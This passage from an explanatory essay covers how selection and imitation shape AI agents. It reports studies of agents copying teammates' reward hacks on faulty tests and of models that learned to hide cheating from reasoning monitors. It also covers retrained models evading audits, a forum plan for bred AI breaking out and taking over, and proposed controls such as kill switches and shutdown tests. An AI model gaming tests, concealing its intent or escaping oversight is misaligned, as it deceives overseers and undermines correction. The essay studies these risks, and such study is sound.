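Using the tool deducted 0.7 points from an agent's score, and answering without it deducted 0.2. On an easy problem worth 1.2 points, an agent that would get the answer right anyway earned 1.0 without the tool and only 0.5 with it. On a hard problem worth 5 points, the tool was worth using if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. But the agents applied what they had learned from easy problems to hard ones. Over five rounds, one trained version's use of the tool on hard problems fell from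 57 to 17 percent, and its accuracy fell from 59 to 45 percent, below the original model's 50 percent after the same experience.

In another experiment, eight agents chose whether to collude. If at least four did, each colluder gained 20 percent, and if fewer did, each colluder lost 20 percent. Training reduced the initial rate of collusion from 77 percent to 57 or 36 percent, depending on the method. When success required only two or four colluders, early successes led more agents to join in, but when it required six or eight, early failures discouraged them.

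However, "collusion" is a misleading name for this behaviour. In the example prompt, agents could invest in a "shared public pool", and the feedback included the words "cooperation succeeded". The agents did abandon a trained preference when it cost them money, but the prompt gave them no reason to think that investing was wrong.

Training held up better in a third experiment, in which agents negotiated over quantities such as a city's night-time noise limit. Agents trained to keep to their assigned side rarely departed from it over six rounds, while untrained ones did so increasingly often.

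### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026) studied a clearer kind of misconduct in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish, so they could pass only by breaking a rule.

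Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In many conditions, they could see a record of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. The table gives this model's results from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
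| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them then cheated. Vaid considers two explanations. The word "accepted" may have acted as permission, which would explain why changing the label changed the agents' behaviour. The cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that honest code could not, which would explain why many copied it even after the reviewer had rejected it.

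Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82 percent if it showed that the cheat had already been accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Without warnings, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. In the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated.

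Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats, so one good result may not carry over to other models or settings.

### What the agents inherited

The models' weights stayed fixed during all these experiments, so any change in behaviour had to pass from one round to the next in text.

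| Experiment | What passed on | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, bidding | Rewritten instructions | The same agent |
| Han and colleagues, mathematics | A history of choices and rewards | The same agent |
| Han and colleagues, shared pool | Everyone's choices and rewards | The whole group |
| Vaid, programming | Teammates' code | Other agents |

The bidding and mathematics experiments involved learning, not evolution. A single agent adjusted its behaviour after seeing the results, and nobody selectively copied successful agents. The bidders revised their instructions only once, so Ying and colleagues' description of deception as "evolutionarily stable" goes well beyond what they tested.

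Vaid's experiments come closer. The agents' solutions varied, some attracted more imitators than others, and the imitations used strategies similar to the originals even though agents wrote their own code. Lewontin allowed for cultural inheritance, so we can say that cheating evolved among the agents, much as a fashion evolves among people, although the agents themselves did not evolve.

This kind of inheritance was also fragile. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 percent against 32 percent. The effect could last longer if developers trained new models on records that contained successful cheats, but Vaid did not test this.

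None of these experiments used human judges either. They show that agents respond to whatever a judge or test rewards, but the claim that selecting for human approval would produce deception over many generations is supported mainly by mathematical models.

### Can developers retrain against deception?

Boudry accepts that digital organisms have evolved deception when people did not choose the winners, though only in sandboxes. He expects commercial AI to be different, because companies retrain models they catch deceiving people. The results from Avida support his view to some extent, since Ofria eventually stopped the organisms from evading his control. Anthropic's success in training its models out of blackmail is also evidence that companies can remove bad behaviour they have found.

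But retraining can teach a model to hide the behaviour instead. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and others, who used a monitor to detect cheating in models' written reasoning and penalised the models for it during training. Under strong pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning. Penalising reasoning is a particularly risky form of retraining because a model can change its written reasoning without changing its behaviour.

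Suppose a company has 100 deceptive models and its audit catches 90 of them. Retraining makes 81 of these honest and teaches the other nine to deceive in ways that the audit misses. Including the ten that the audit missed the first time, 19 deceptive models remain. Boudry would be right that retraining had greatly reduced deception, but a second run of the same audit would find none. The company could discover the remaining 19 only through checks that the models had not learned to evade, such as independent monitoring of what they did after release.

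## How artificial minds should be built if these arguments hold

The simplest way to avoid producing agents that evade their breeders is to write a program by hand or train a single network by gradient descent instead of breeding agents. This choice rests on Zador and LeCun's view that survival instincts come from natural selection.

Avoiding evolution removes less danger than it seems to. Gradient descent, not evolution, produced the models that blackmailed engineers in tests. Companies and customers also choose among finished products, so even hand-written office assistants could become harder to remove over the years. Designers who give up evolution also lose solutions that nobody would have thought of, such as the robots that reached a light by spinning.

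### Evolving only what people can check

Designers could keep some of this inventiveness by evolving small parts and building the rest of the agent in other ways. This suits designers worried about substitute goals, because a test that covers everything a part might have to do would reveal any wrong behavior.

Sorting is a good example. GenProg's empty list would have failed a test that also checked whether the program returned the same numbers it received. For one kind of sorting program, the sorting network, designers can even test every case that matters. A sorting network is a fixed series of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Any network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort every list of numbers, so a network for 16 numbers needs only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests. If it passes them all, it will sort any 16 numbers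 correctly, even if its design looks strange.

Most of what people want from an agent has no such test, which also limits where the objective scores that Harris recommends can be used. Nobody can list every arrangement of lamps, walls and technicians that a docking robot might meet, or every request for advice that an agent might receive. A part can also do harm that its test does not measure, as the program that deleted the answer files did. Each part should therefore run without access to anything it does not need. Parts that pass their own tests can still fail together. For example, a route planner may assume the robot can stop within one metre, while an evolved motor controller that did well in its speed test needs two.

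### Keeping reproduction in human hands

Eiben and colleagues expect people to evolve whole robots anyway, for work in places such as mines and other planets. They propose controlling where the robots reproduce. Like Boudry and Friederich, they rely on people to decide which agents get copied.

Eiben and colleagues propose that robots reproduce only in a central facility, where 3D printers and robot arms would build each body. The staff could check a genome before building the robot, test the finished robot and stop all reproduction with a kill switch. They could also limit the number of robots. If ten robots each built one copy a month, and the copies did the same, there would be 40,960 robots after a year. If a facility made ten robots a month instead, there would be 130. Eiben and colleagues compare uncontrolled multiplication to a plague of locusts, which can cause a famine although a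 single locust is harmless.

Eiben and colleagues suggest two further measures. Computer models could predict where evolution was heading, and designers could give the robots values that left them with no wish to reproduce by themselves. But they accept that such predictions are not currently possible. Values can also mutate like any other inherited trait, so the facility would have to check that each new robot still had them.

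Selection could favour robots that evade these controls. Eiben and colleagues think robots are very unlikely to find another way to reproduce, but would still guard against it by making robots depend on an ingredient that only people supply. They think robots are more likely to stop sharing data about their activities, which a built-in recorder like an aircraft's black box could partly prevent.

The staff may be harder to protect. People might grow fond of robots with big eyes or lovable sounds and give them extra energy, let them reproduce or hesitate to switch them off. They might also come to see the population as a form of life and feel that using the kill switch was wrong. Letting appealing robots breed slightly more often would be another case of unconscious selection.

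Unlike a robot, which needs motors and batteries, a program needs only storage and a computer to run on. Müller and colleagues still want people to control the copying of AI, and to treat variants of a model as genetic material. According to The Brighter Side of News, their proposals include human approval before a system deploys or hosts itself, licensing, staged releases and routine tests for deception. People would also review adapters (small sets of weights added to a model) and models made by merging others.

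The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research demands that this control be complete. That demand is hard to meet because people have already released many open-weight models, so complete control could apply only to later ones.

In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Chassang (2026) also compares weak laboratory security to low doses of antibiotics. Doses too low to stop ordinary bacteria select for resistant ones. Similarly, a laboratory that tests agents behind weak security may teach them how to get out, and everyone else shares the risk. He recommends stricter containment for experiments that could produce more dangerous abilities. He also suggests keeping some of the strongest models out of general use, so that other agents cannot adapt to the models that monitor them.

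Controls on copying would also have to cover techniques and beliefs, not just models. As Chassang notes, the reports on the Hugging Face attack do not suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves. They passed on techniques and beliefs through a message board, which a rule against copying a model's weights would not have prevented. One later agent adopted an earlier agent's mistaken account of how the scorer worked.

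### Thresholds for evolvability

Rana and Singh want regulators to examine the whole system around a model and ask whether it could begin to evolve. They propose assessing five properties:

- copying: whether the system can start new instances of itself;
- inheritance: whether prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters persist;
- variation: whether the system can rewrite, retrain or merge its parts;
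- selection: whether benchmarks, sales, user engagement or success at evading controls affect which versions last;
- access: whether it can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures.

A system can acquire some of these properties without anyone training a new model. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. Current rules focus on a model's capabilities and intended uses, so they could miss such changes.

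Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep records of each agent's ancestry, including its prompts and memories as well as its weights. Agents would not be allowed to acquire cloud computers by themselves or deploy themselves without supervision. Every variant would need a digital signature that people could revoke, and developers would have to test whether agents still accepted shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

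Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of theirs are yes-or-no rules, and they do not say how much inheritance or variation is too much. Regulators could adapt the reproduction number from epidemiology, *R*, which here would be the average number of further copies each copy makes before someone deletes it. If *R* is 0.8, one escaped agent leads to 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 4 further copies on average before the line dies out. If *R* is above 1, the copies can keep multiplying.

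Agents with a low *R* could still spread if they escaped often. Suppose one new copy in 1,000 has a change that raises its *R* above 1. After 250 escapes there would be about 1,000 copies, and the chance that at least one had such a change would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Regulators would therefore have to limit escapes too. They would also have to estimate *R* in a closed test, where an agent might, like Ofria's organisms, copy itself less than it would outside.

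### Breeding for good values

People can breed foxes for tameness, and perhaps they could breed artificial minds for morality in the same way. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys many ways to make AGI (AI with abilities as general as a person's) safe. One is to select agents in each generation for morality as well as intelligence. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had discussed evolving moral agents in *Moral Machines* (2009), where they call this a bottom-up approach because moral behaviour would develop through trial and error rather than from a programmer's rules.

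In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom objects that a powerful search may find a mind that passes the formal test but is not what people intended. Suppose a breeder wants trustworthy agents and removes those that break promises. An agent that never makes a promise would never be removed. If the breeder then rewards agents for each promise they keep, they may promise only trivial things. Bostrom points out that the danger would disappear if people could write a test that captured everything they wanted, but they were supposed to be able to use evolution without doing that. He also worries about the minds that might suffer during the search.

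The objection is weaker for agents that people can watch and correct. A breeder of moral agents could revise the test after each failure, as Sims did with his falling creatures, provided that the failures were visible and people survived them. Neither condition is safe to assume for a mind much more intelligent than its breeder.

*Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes omitting a moral test for most of the process. Human evolution produced minds with human values at least once, so designers could try to reproduce the conditions that mattered. The substitutes in the contraception example, such as love and friendship, would then become the intended result.

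Designers would first work out which features of human evolution shaped our values. Romantic love between long-term partners might be one. They would then build a simulated world with as many of these features as their resources allowed. As the simulated beings approached human ability, designers could breed them for cooperation and caution. Finally, the beings would become superintelligent, break out and take over the Earth before anyone built a worse AI. According to the post, fewer than 100 features would quite possibly be enough to achieve half the value of an AI with fully human values.

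The post gives the plan less than a 20 percent chance of being a good idea. Six conditions have to hold, and even if each had an independent 75 percent chance, the chance of all six holding would be only 18 percent. Keeping the required computing low enough may be the hardest. The post suggests that developers might agree to use the method if it needed three times as much computing as ordinary AI, but perhaps not if it needed 1,000 times as much.

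One commenter replied that the plan could succeed only by a very low standard, such as an AI no worse than a hot-tempered, dangerous person who grew up on another planet. The commenter was fairly optimistic that methods that do not use evolution could meet that standard. Another pointed out that even people from similar backgrounds disagree about whether simulated minds matter morally, so a superintelligence on one side of that dispute might create a future that the other side would consider a catastrophe.

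*Morality as Cooperation Part I*, another forum essay, suggests that if human morality evolved, artificial evolution or gradient descent might also discover a universal morality. But Hendrycks's point about reciprocity applies here too, since AI agents that no longer needed people might evolve a morality that left people out.

### Agents that keep each other in line

Chassang tested whether a population of agents could keep serving people who gave them nothing in return and no longer decided which agents to copy. In his simulation, 100 farms grow either barley or hops, and a language model makes each farm's decisions. In each round, every barley farm meets a hops farm, and if both agree to trade, they make beer. Each farm then chooses how much beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion. Forty farms close every round. Farms that invest more are more likely to win the vacant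 places, and the new farms inherit the winners' written rules.

Sending beer to people therefore reduces the number of farms that inherit the rule to do so. The rules also change, because in every round the model revises each farm's list in the light of its results. Chassang compared four sets of starting rules:

- *altruists* send at least half of their beer to people and trade with anyone;
- *enforcers* do the same, but refuse partners that do not commit to sending at least 40 percent;
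- *norm enforcers* also refuse partners that are not selective about their own partners in the same way;
- *pragmatic enforcers* start with the norm enforcers' restrictions but relax them when average sharing falls below 40 percent, and send only 30 percent of their beer if their partner does not commit to sharing.

The table gives averages for ten runs of 100 rounds with each set of rules.

| Starting rules | Share of beer sent to people | Units sent to people | Units produced | Successful trades |
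|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcers | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcers | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcers | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcers sent people a larger share than ordinary enforcers did, but hardly any more beer, because they refused so many trades. Pragmatic enforcers did best, but sharing declined in all four groups, and in the last 20 rounds the first three sent people only about 6 percent of their beer.

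A mathematical model helps explain why strict rules eventually fail. Suppose norm enforcers trade only with each other and send a share *s* of their beer to people. Selfish farms send nothing, but can trade only with other selfish farms. If *u* is the proportion of selfish farms, the two types grow at these rates:

selfish = *u*

norm enforcer = (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*)

When *s* is one half, selfish farms grow faster once they make up more than a third of the population. The rules stop a single selfish farm among 100, which finds no partner and soon disappears. But repeated mutations can push selfish farms past one third by chance, whereas norm enforcers would need more than two thirds of the population to displace selfish farms. In a population of ten, one selfish farm is 512 times as likely to take over from norm enforcers as one norm enforcer is to take over from selfish farms.

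In the model, pragmatic enforcers avoid this trap by sharing their beer and trading selectively only when they have a large majority. Otherwise they keep their beer and trade with everyone, so they never grow more slowly than selfish farms. If mutations are very rare and the thresholds are high enough, nearly all farms are pragmatic at least half the time. But when there are too few pragmatic farms, people get nothing from them.

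The model assumes that a selfish farm is as likely to mutate into a sharing one as a sharing farm is to become selfish. Chassang thinks this is too optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a rule than to rediscover it. In the simulation, sharing rules gradually became conditional or were replaced by notes about which seeds grew best.

Chassang also made mutations very frequent to save time and money. In each round, the model had a 25 percent chance of replacing one of a given farm's ten possible rules with a new one. If it was equally likely to replace any of the ten, the farm's sharing rule had a 2.5 percent chance of being replaced. Only about 8 percent of sharing rules would then last 100 rounds (0.975¹⁰⁰), even if sharing did the farms no harm. Much of the decline may therefore come from unreliable copying, which designers could reduce by protecting the sharing rule from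 revision.

The farms could also read each other's actual rules, so a selfish farm could not pretend to share. Outside a simulation, agents like Lo and Zhao's display agents might pretend to. The method also needs many independent producers, because a company that grew its own barley and hops could ignore a boycott.

### Giving agents drives of their own

Chassang's farms lost a rule that their designer wanted to keep. The opposite problem arises when an agent keeps following a rule after the world has changed. People usually write the rules that tell an AI agent when to continue, try again or stop. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes giving agents an adaptive internal drive to make these decisions, while a language model determines how to carry them out.

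Shkolnikov tested only the drive, using a simulated body that moved around a dish. A controller with 20 adjustable numbers helped steer it. The controller's lifetime ran down 20 times more slowly when the body was near food. When the lifetime ran out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller took over the same body. The controllers received no reward for approaching food, but those that stayed near it lasted longer and had more chances to be copied.

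In the first version, a separate guidance system pulled the body roughly towards the food. Selection favoured controllers that pushed steadily backwards, which held the body just inside the feeding area without using its sensors, although steering by them would have worked better. Shkolnikov then made the guidance out of date, and the controllers evolved to use the food sensor. In three runs, they kept the body in the feeding area 68 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the best constant push.

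Finally, Shkolnikov swapped the sensor's left and right signals. Populations that could no longer evolve steered away from the food and spent less than 1 percent of their time near it. Those that kept evolving learned the new arrangement and did better than the best constant push in all three runs.

The ability to replace a harmful habit is useful, but the same process could replace a safety habit if losing it helped the agent last longer. Shkolnikov says the experiment implies this risk but did not test it. Van Hateren warned of a similar drift.

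Shkolnikov would therefore keep certain controls outside the drive. The agent could not increase its own permissions, create passwords or other credentials for itself, erase records of its actions or change which signals counted as success. Separate software would decide whether each action was allowed. But Shkolnikov did not test these controls or connect the drive to a language model. The experiment also does not show whether such an agent would resist being switched off.

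A designer who agrees with Zador and LeCun has a good reason to avoid drives of this kind, because they restore the link between behaviour and survival that AI otherwise lacks. Shkolnikov notes that a finished drive need not evolve or reproduce, but it would still adapt to whatever kept the agent going. An agent that people can easily reach could instead stop and ask for help when its sensor readings no longer made sense. A drive is easier to justify in a robot on another planet, which might fail before help arrived, but that robot would also be much harder to correct.
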